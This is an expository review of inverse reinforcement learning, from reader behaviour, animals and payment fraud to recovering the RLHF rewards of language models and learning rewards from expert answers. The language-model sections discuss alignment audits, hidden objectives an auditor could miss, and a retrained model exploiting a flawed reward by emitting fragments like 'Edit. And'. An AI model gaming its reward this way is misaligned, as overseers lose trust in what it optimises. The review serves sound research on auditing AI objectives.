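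log 0.90 + 2.30 − 0.9 × 3.00 = −0.50

Nine in ten readers read chapter 5, but its inferred reward is negative, which implies that they put up with it to reach chapter 6. The model predicts that only 38 per cent would read it if the platform ended the story there. The log-policy reward fits the original record equally well but predicts that 90 per cent still would.

*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) gives an outside option as an example of an action whose reward can reasonably be set to zero. Setting the reward for leaving to zero is generally plausible for serial fiction, but cliffhangers are a problem. Suppose chapter 5 ends on one, and leaving without reading chapter 6 causes a frustration worth −1. The same departures then imply a value of only 2.00 at chapter 6 and a reward of +0.40 for reading chapter 5. If the story instead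 ended at chapter 5 with no cliffhanger, these values predict that 60 per cent would read that chapter, compared with 38 per cent when leaving is always assigned zero. The original record can't show which forecast is right.

The method also sorts readers into groups with different rewards. Lee and colleagues found that two groups, one that mostly pays and one that mostly waits, accounted for most of the reading and nearly all the purchases. In their simulations of other pricing policies, readers willing to pay a lot sometimes bought more later if weak episodes were free, because free access kept them reading until the story improved. Under the model, the recommended policy is therefore to charge for the most engaging episodes and leave the weaker ones free.

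According to Rawat and Rust, the study's model also passed a test like the one in Mexico. They say that the model, fitted to the control group in a field experiment, accurately predicted how the treated group changed its behaviour. They report this in one sentence without figures, and the study's abstract describes only the platform's records and the simulated policies. The result deserves less weight than the Mexican one until someone can compare the predictions with the outcomes.

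A separate study may already provide a suitable test. *Pay Now or Wait to Unlock?*, by Lee, Kumar and Sudhir, examined what happened when an American fiction platform shortened the wait for free episodes by different amounts, across 10,000 series and more than a million users. Shorter waits led people to read more. Moderate cuts could also raise revenue, but drastic ones could reduce it because readers waited instead of paying. Researchers could fit a model to records from before the change and check whether it predicts both results.

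Predicting the response to a shorter wait would be harder than predicting the response to a subsidy, because a shorter wait changes what follows an action. econirl's *AIRL-Het*, the documentation for a software version of the method, reports a test on simulated readers with known rewards. The test measures how much value a policy planned on the recovered reward loses compared with the best policy under the true reward. The worst loss was 0.014 after a change in the reward and 0.007 after the removal of an option, but 0.119 after a change in where actions lead. The simulated readers received nothing for leaving, so the test does not show how a cliffhanger would affect the forecasts.

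### Worms and mice

With animals, researchers can change the conditions at will, but the best-known studies have mostly used IRL to describe behaviour. *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning* (Yamaguchi et al., 2018) used it to study the roundworm *C. elegans* on a surface warmer at one end. Worms that grew up with food prefer the temperature they grew up at, while starved worms avoid it. The IRL analysis showed that fed worms respond to both the temperature and how quickly it is changing, while starved worms respond only to the temperature.

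Yamaguchi and colleagues sensibly fitted the fed and starved worms separately. Hunger changes what a worm seeks, so a reward inferred from fed worms would have predicted the wrong direction for starved ones. An inferred reward can predict behaviour after a change in conditions only if the change doesn't alter the reward itself. A fairer test would be whether the reward inferred from fed worms predicts how fed worms move on a surface with a different pattern of temperatures.

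Mice change their goals within a single recording. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, modelled the reward of mice in a labyrinth as a weighted mixture of maps, each giving every place in the maze a value. The weights drift over time, so a mouse can value water at one moment and exploring at another. Ke and colleagues (2025) instead let the reward switch between hidden goals and depend on where the animal had recently been. Including this history improved the model's account of the mice's behaviour.

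These models can describe an animal that a fixed reward would misrepresent, but allowing the goal to switch makes predictions harder to make and to refute. To predict where a mouse will go after someone moves the water, an observer needs to know which goal will be active as well as what each goal rewards. If the mouse goes elsewhere, the observer can always say that its goal had switched. To make the prediction testable, the observer would have to state in advance how often they expect switches and what would count as a failure.

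### Payment fraud

Fraudsters also change their behaviour as conditions change, since they learn about the system they are trying to beat from each rejected payment. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) infers a reward from records of fraud at the payment company Ant International. The reward is a weighted sum of features, some of which combine an action with the previous result, such as switching cards but keeping the same device after a rejection.

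They trained a policy on this reward to generate new sequences of fraudulent payments, and added them to the training data for fraud detectors. In a 30-day trial on live payments, the share of fraud that appeared among the riskiest 2 per cent of payments rose from 40.7 to 43.9 per cent for one detector and from 41.8 to 44.6 per cent for another. The company caught 393 more fraudulent payments and prevented $9,738 in losses.

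Learning a reward seems to have helped, at least for the company's main detector. In tests on recorded payments, He and colleagues also generated sequences by copying fraudsters' choices, with the same set of possible actions at each step. These sequences made the main detector slightly worse at ranking fraudulent payments above legitimate ones, while sequences generated from the inferred reward made it slightly better. For one of the other three detectors, however, repeating real examples of fraud worked better than either kind of generated sequence.

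This is evidence that the invented sequences are useful, but not that they correctly forecast what fraudsters will do, because a detector can benefit from unusual examples that no fraudster would produce. The policy also trained against a fixed simulation of the company's approvals and rejections, so it never had to respond to a new rule. A direct test would be to record, before the company tightens its checks, a prediction of which cards, amounts and delays fraudsters will try afterwards.

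## Can the training objective of a language model be inferred from its text?

Researchers who study families, readers or fraudsters have no true reward to check an estimate against. For a chatbot trained by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), researchers can use the reward model from its training, which scores answers according to people's preferences. Developers commonly fit the reward model to people's comparisons of answers using the Bradley–Terry model, in which an answer that scores one point more than another is preferred in 73 per cent of comparisons. They then train the language model to score well, with a penalty for differing too much from the original model.

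### Text as states and actions

*Inverse-RLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) describes writing as a Markov decision process. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and the action is the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. If the state is "The color of the sky" and the model picks "is", the next state is "The color of the sky is". The observer knows these dynamics exactly, and they never change, because adding a given token to a given text always produces the same new text. Potential shaping is therefore less of a problem than it was for the commuter. The reward usually comes only at the end, when the reward model scores the whole answer.

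The drift penalty also makes the reward easier to find, at least in theory. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, give a formula for the model that training should end with:

P_after(answer) ∝ P_before(answer) × exp(r(answer) / c)

Here r is the reward and c is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model gives a particular polite answer to some prompt 20 per cent of the time before training and 40 per cent afterwards, and a particular insult 10 per cent of the time before and 1 per cent afterwards. The polite answer has become twice as likely and the insult a tenth as likely, so their rewards differ by c × log 20, or about 3c. Someone who knew both models' probabilities could work out the reward of every answer to that prompt this way, up to a constant and a scale.

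Real training rarely reaches this ideal end point, and it changes some habits unrelated to the reward. The reward also explains little of the model's behaviour. In the formula, it accounts only for the change from P_before, which supplies the grammar, knowledge and most of the style.

### Recovering a toxicity reward from two small models

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tried to recover a known reward from two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They trained both models using an existing toxicity classifier as the true reward, with the sign reversed so that less offensive text scored higher. The recovered reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in a model's internal representation of a text. They fitted the weights with a maximum margin method, which pushes the scores of harmless texts above those of toxic ones and penalises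 wrongly ordered pairs more heavily.

It isn't entirely clear which texts the researchers used. Their description of the method pairs harmless text from the trained model with toxic text from the untrained one, but in their description of the experiments, each round draws 50 toxic and 50 harmless sentences from Jigsaw, a public collection of labelled comments. If the labels came from Jigsaw, the method learned partly from human labellers' judgements instead of the model's behaviour. But the fits failed when RLHF had barely changed the models' text, which suggests that the models' own text mattered.

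The paper's headline figure is an accuracy of "up to 85%" in predicting human preferences. This is the share of 500 held-out Jigsaw sentences that the recovered reward correctly labels as toxic or harmless. Half are toxic, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The main text gives accuracies of 84 per cent for the smaller model and 89 for the larger, but the error rates in an appendix imply about 75 and 85. The table uses the figures from the appendix.

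| Recovered reward | Harmless sentences labelled correctly | Toxic sentences labelled correctly | All sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 99.2% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| 410M | 74.0% | 95.2% | 84.6% |
| 70M, after ineffective RLHF | 100% | 0% | 50.0% |
| 410M, after ineffective RLHF | 97.6% | 18.4% | 58.0% |

The reward inferred from the smaller model misses half of the toxic sentences, while the one inferred from the larger model classifies a quarter of the harmless sentences as toxic. The true reward was the same kind of toxicity score in both cases, so at least one of these error patterns comes from the fitting.

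Human labels are also the wrong standard for an audit, which should recover the reward used in training, including its mistakes. The published figures imply that the true classifier labels only about 83 per cent of the test sentences correctly. The larger model's reward is right on 14.6 per cent of the sentences the classifier gets wrong. Joselowitz and colleagues count this in the reward's favour, but for an auditor it is a failure to recover the reward used in training.

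The larger model's reward agrees with the classifier on 72.0 per cent of sentences. The useless reward in the third row, which labels every sentence harmless, agrees on 64.2 per cent. This comparison may be a little unfair to the method, because adding a constant to a reward can change its labels without changing the behaviour it produces. A distance such as EPIC, which such constants do not affect, would have been a better test.

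The differences are clearer in individual sentences. Deleting the insult from the end of a rude request to stop editing a web page raises the true reward from 1.28 to 4.13. The smaller model's reward hardly changes, from 1.37 to 1.39. The larger model's reward rises from −8.74 to −2.27, which still classifies the polite version as toxic.

The fit also produced a different reward after each of its 60 passes through the data. Eight of these rewards labelled sentences about equally well but differed in how low they scored toxic text and how high they scored harmless text. Because a single classifier supplied the true reward, these differences show only how uncertain the inferred reward is. Joselowitz and colleagues, however, see them as a strength, because the rewards might represent different human preferences.

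They then tested the recovered rewards by training new models on them with 15 random seeds. The table shows the measured probability of toxic text on a public set of prompts.

| Training | 70M | 410M |
|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 12.4% | 23.7% |
| True reward | 6.7% | 22.2% |
| Recovered reward | 6.2% | 22.3% |
| Reward recovered after ineffective RLHF | 16.5% | 23.6% |

For the smaller model, the recovered reward did slightly better than the true one, though the difference is within the variation between seeds. This is impressive, given that the recovered reward misses half of the toxic sentences. The larger model's result is much less informative, because even the true reward lowered its toxicity by only 1.5 percentage points, and almost any harmless reward would have come close to matching that.

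### Keeping a distribution over rewards

A single estimate gives an auditor no warning of how much it might be wrong. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, therefore infer a probability distribution over rewards, as Ramachandran and Amir did for small problems. They treat a whole answer as one action, so there is no planning to do. The audit has four steps:

1. A model from before RLHF and one from after it continue the same prompts, by about 20 tokens.
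2. The program converts each continuation into a fixed list of features, taken from a language model's internal representation. The reward is a weighted sum of them, and every weight starts with a bell-shaped prior centred on zero.
3. The program assumes that the trained model's continuation is probably the better one, with a probability that depends on the difference in reward, as in the Bradley–Terry model. It then estimates a mean and a spread for each weight.
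4. The resulting distribution becomes the prior for the next batch of pairs, for five batches in all.

This is a sensible way to look for the reward. With unlimited data and no restriction on the reward's form, the fit would return the logarithm of P_after/P_before, the quantity in the formula above. The inferred reward would also reflect any side effects of training. If RLHF happened to make answers shorter, the inferred reward would favour short answers.

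Bou and colleagues tested seven models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. Most of the tests again used a toxicity classifier as the true reward, and some used a reward model for helpfulness. The last column of the table gives the chance that a good text scores higher than a bad one; guessing would give 0.5.

| Reward and model | Pairs ranked correctly | Chance that a good text outscores a bad one |
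|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, Llama-3.2-1B | 75.2% | 0.83 |
| Toxicity, Llama-3.1-8B | 77.3% | 0.92 |
| Helpfulness, Llama-3.2-1B | 72.5% | 0.70 |
| Helpfulness, Llama-3.1-8B | 72.9% | 0.70 |

A score of 75 per cent on pairs may be better than it looks, because two models often give equally good answers. If half of the pairs had no difference to detect, 75 per cent would be the best possible score. The score may also mean that the reward detects more than toxicity. Before RLHF, at most about 26 per cent of the models' continuations were toxic, even on high-risk prompts. If the only distinction were between toxic and harmless text, a perfect detector would rank about 63 per cent of pairs correctly. The rest of the score must come from finer differences in toxicity or from side effects of training, and the pair score cannot separate these two sources.

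For a larger model, the toxicity reward became clearly better at scoring single texts, while the helpfulness reward hardly improved. Helpfulness probably depends more on the question than toxicity does, and a reward computed from the answer's features may miss that.

### Does narrowing the distribution make it right?

Bou and colleagues measure the remaining ambiguity by the log-determinant of the distribution, which adds up the logarithms of the weights' variances. For Llama-3.2-1B, it fell from −196 after one round of fitting to −897 after five. Because the model's representation has 2,048 numbers, each with its own weight, this amounts to a fall of only about 29 per cent in a typical weight's variance.

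Exact Bayesian updating gives the same answer whether the data arrive in one batch or five, so the narrowing over several rounds must come from extra data, extra fitting or the program's approximation. A distribution can also narrow around the wrong reward if the true one is not a weighted sum of the chosen features. Accuracy on pairs was slightly lower after five rounds, at 75.2 per cent against 76.0, although single texts were easier to classify.

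The distribution of inferred rewards is more useful as a warning about unfamiliar text. Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and tested which signal best identified the affected outputs. The spread of the inferred rewards ranked an affected output above a clean one 86 to 88 per cent of the time. The average inferred reward did so 63 to 71 per cent of the time, and an ordinary toxicity score was close to chance.

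The reported correlation between the reward's uncertainty and a text's distance from the training data is 0.989. Most of this follows from how the variance is calculated. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, its variance is the sum of the squared features, each multiplied by the variance of its weight, so it grows as a text moves away from the average. An auditor can use the uncertainty to spot strange prompts, but it won't reveal errors on ordinary prompts where the uncertainty is low.

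The retraining test was the most informative part of the audit. A model trained on the reward from the first round learned to avoid toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And", and it ended up more toxic than models trained on later rewards. Models trained on the rewards from rounds two to five wrote fluent continuations and, averaged over five runs, became less toxic about as quickly as with the true reward. An auditor who checked only ranking accuracy after the first round could easily have missed the problem with the first reward.

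### From one trait to a whole objective

The experiments by Bou and colleagues support the claim that researchers can recover a reward that reproduces much of the change made by RLHF when they know which trait it targeted, have the model from before training, and choose prompts that bring the trait out. This is narrower than the paper's description of the method as a way to verify what language models are "truly trying to achieve".

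An outside auditor of a commercial chatbot may have none of these advantages. Joselowitz and colleagues suggest choosing prompts that capture the property of interest, but the auditor must already suspect that property to do so. Suppose a company rewards its chatbot for avoiding insults and also for recommending the company's products. An auditor who used only prompts likely to provoke insults would find the toxicity reward and pass the retraining test, but miss the reward for recommending products.

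Retraining can hide errors in the recovered reward because the new model starts from the same base model and is penalised for moving away from it. The base model already supplies fluency and knowledge, so the recovered reward needs to be right only about the trait being tested, and only for answers the base model is fairly likely to give. A deployed model may also have been trained on a combination of several rewards and example answers, so its behaviour may not reflect any single reward.

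The helpfulness results extend somewhat beyond one trait, and they are noticeably weaker. A more demanding audit would give auditors a model with several hidden rewards without telling them how many there were or which prompts would reveal them.

### Learning a reward from example answers

IRL can also help train a language model when developers have good example answers but no reward model. The usual method is *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains the model to predict each token of the examples. This is behavioural cloning applied to text, and it has the same weakness. The model is trained only to continue an expert's text, but in use it has to continue its own, so an early mistake can lead to more.

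Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adapted IQ-Learn to text and found that it differs from supervised fine-tuning by one term. For each token of an example answer, the program minimises

−log π(a | s) + λ (log π(a | s) + V(s) − β V(s′))²

The first term is the supervised fine-tuning objective. The expression in brackets is the reward implied by the policy and the values, as in the earlier discussion of identifiability, so the second term discourages large rewards. It also links each choice of token to the value of the text that follows. When λ is zero, only supervised fine-tuning remains.

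On summarising, translation and school mathematics, the new method performed slightly better than supervised fine-tuning and gave more varied answers. With very little training data, supervised fine-tuning began to overfit, but the new method didn't. The method can learn from a fixed set of examples, so it usually needs little extra computation. An update on the smallest model took 196 milliseconds, compared with 189 for supervised fine-tuning, though on the largest model the new method took about a third longer.

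No true reward existed for these examples, so Wulfmeier and colleagues compared the inferred rewards with standard measures of quality, using a version of their method that also learns from the model's own answers. The rank correlation was 0.64 with one measure of summary quality, 0.43 with measures of translation quality and 0.17 with correctness in mathematics. Rewards extracted after plain supervised fine-tuning had correlations near zero. The summary and translation measures count overlap with a reference text, which a reward learned from reference texts should favour, so those correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. The weak correlation with correctness comes from a more independent test.

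### Who wrote it, or how good it is?

A simpler way to get a reward is to train a classifier to distinguish expert answers from the model's own. Sun and van der Schaar explain that this can fail if GPT-4 or a human expert wrote the examples, because the classifier can succeed by recognising a favourite verb or a layout. A model trained on that reward would learn to imitate those habits without giving better answers.

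Their solution is to fine-tune the model on the expert's examples, then train the classifier to distinguish the fine-tuned model's answers, instead of the expert's text, from the original model's answers. Both sets of answers come from closely related models, so superficial differences matter less. An optimal classifier again computes log(P_after/P_before), this time for supervised fine-tuning. Picking the highest-scoring answer pushes the model further in the direction fine-tuning already moved it.

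They tested this by sampling many answers from the fine-tuned model and keeping the one that the reward scored highest. GPT-4 judged the results.

| Task and comparison | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, against supervised fine-tuning | 67.7% | 14.7% | 17.6% |
| Helpfulness, against supervised fine-tuning | 93.2% | 3.9% | 2.9% |
| Harmlessness, against a reward learned from preferences | 42.2% | 35.1% | 22.7% |
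| Helpfulness, against a reward learned from preferences | 31.8% | 29.8% | 38.3% |

The reward learned from examples roughly matched one learned from people's comparisons, which is a good result for a method that needs no comparisons. But GPT-4 had also written the example answers, so it may have favoured answers that resembled its own. The test also used the reward only to choose among finished answers, not to train a new model, which would have had far more opportunity to exploit the reward's mistakes.

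### Learning to reason from expert solutions

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) attribute growing interest in this area partly to the success of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Developers often train these models with a *verifier*, a program that checks the final answer. Many tasks have expert solutions but no verifier. For such tasks, two groups have used IRL to learn a reward from the solutions.

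In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) trained a critic to score the steps of a solution. To stop it from just recognising the expert's style, they also counted the model's own solutions as good if they reached the expert's final answer, and counted expert solutions with deliberately added errors as bad.

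Cai and colleagues use the experts' answers but not their reasoning. One language model writes an answer and then, as critic, compares it with the expert's. The critic earns a reward for identifying the expert's answer and can declare a tie. A critic that judged answers one at a time would, like GAIL's discriminator, be reduced to guessing once the model wrote as well as the expert. In a test on mathematics with a small model, judging answers singly lowered accuracy from 41.3 to 36.9 per cent.

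The table shows selected results from both groups. The first four rows are from Fanconi and colleagues and give the best of three versions of their reward. The rest are from Cai and colleagues. All are percentages of correct answers except the last, which is the share of comparisons in which GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to an expert's.

| Task and model | Supervised fine-tuning | Learned reward | Verifier |
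|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 89.0 |
| Mixed academic subjects, Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 50.6 | 53.5 |
| Mixed academic subjects, Llama3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 48.4 |
| Medical questions, Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 67.6 | 69.2 |
| Making 24 from four numbers, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| General mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Poetry, Qwen2.5-7B | 5.9 | 25.0 | – |

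Fanconi and colleagues tested nine combinations of model and subject. The learned reward did better than supervised fine-tuning in seven and worse than the verifier in all nine. Cai and colleagues found the same ranking of the three methods in mathematics. On the number puzzle, raising the limit on reasoning from 256 to 4,096 tokens increased their method's accuracy from 33.1 to 61.3 per cent, while supervised fine-tuning stayed at 40.7 per cent.

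In mathematics, an expert's final answer is nearly a verifier. When Fanconi and colleagues stopped using agreement with that answer, a smaller model's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 56 to 31 per cent. The reward then correlated less with correctness (0.18) than with the format of the answer (0.28). With agreement and deliberate errors included, the correlations were 0.54 with correctness and 0.11 with format. The reward's usefulness therefore came mostly from checking answers, and much less from the experts' reasoning. Cai and colleagues' critic also sees the expert's answer during training, which makes judging answers much easier when only one is right.

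The learned rewards have some use beyond the models that produced them. Fanconi and colleagues used rewards trained with two other models, on three subjects, to choose among 16 answers from Qwen2.5-7B. The choice was better than random in all 18 combinations, by 1.9 to 13.0 percentage points. The rewards could also help locate mistakes. When the researchers planted one error in a correct solution, the largest drop in the best version's reward was within seven tokens of the error 86 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent by chance. But the planted errors were changed numbers and arithmetic signs, much like those in the critic's training data, so the test doesn't show whether the reward would locate an unfamiliar kind of mistake.

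Rewarding each token also made training less stable. On school mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B reached 38.4 per cent with a reward for every token and 85.8 per cent with a reward only at the end.

Poetry is a better test of learning a reward that nobody can write down, because it has no answer key. Cai and colleagues' method won four times as many comparisons with expert poems as supervised fine-tuning did, though it still lost most of them. They asked another language model to judge the poems on literary quality and how well they followed the prompt. Human readers would have to compare the poems before anyone could conclude that the critic had learned what makes a poem good.
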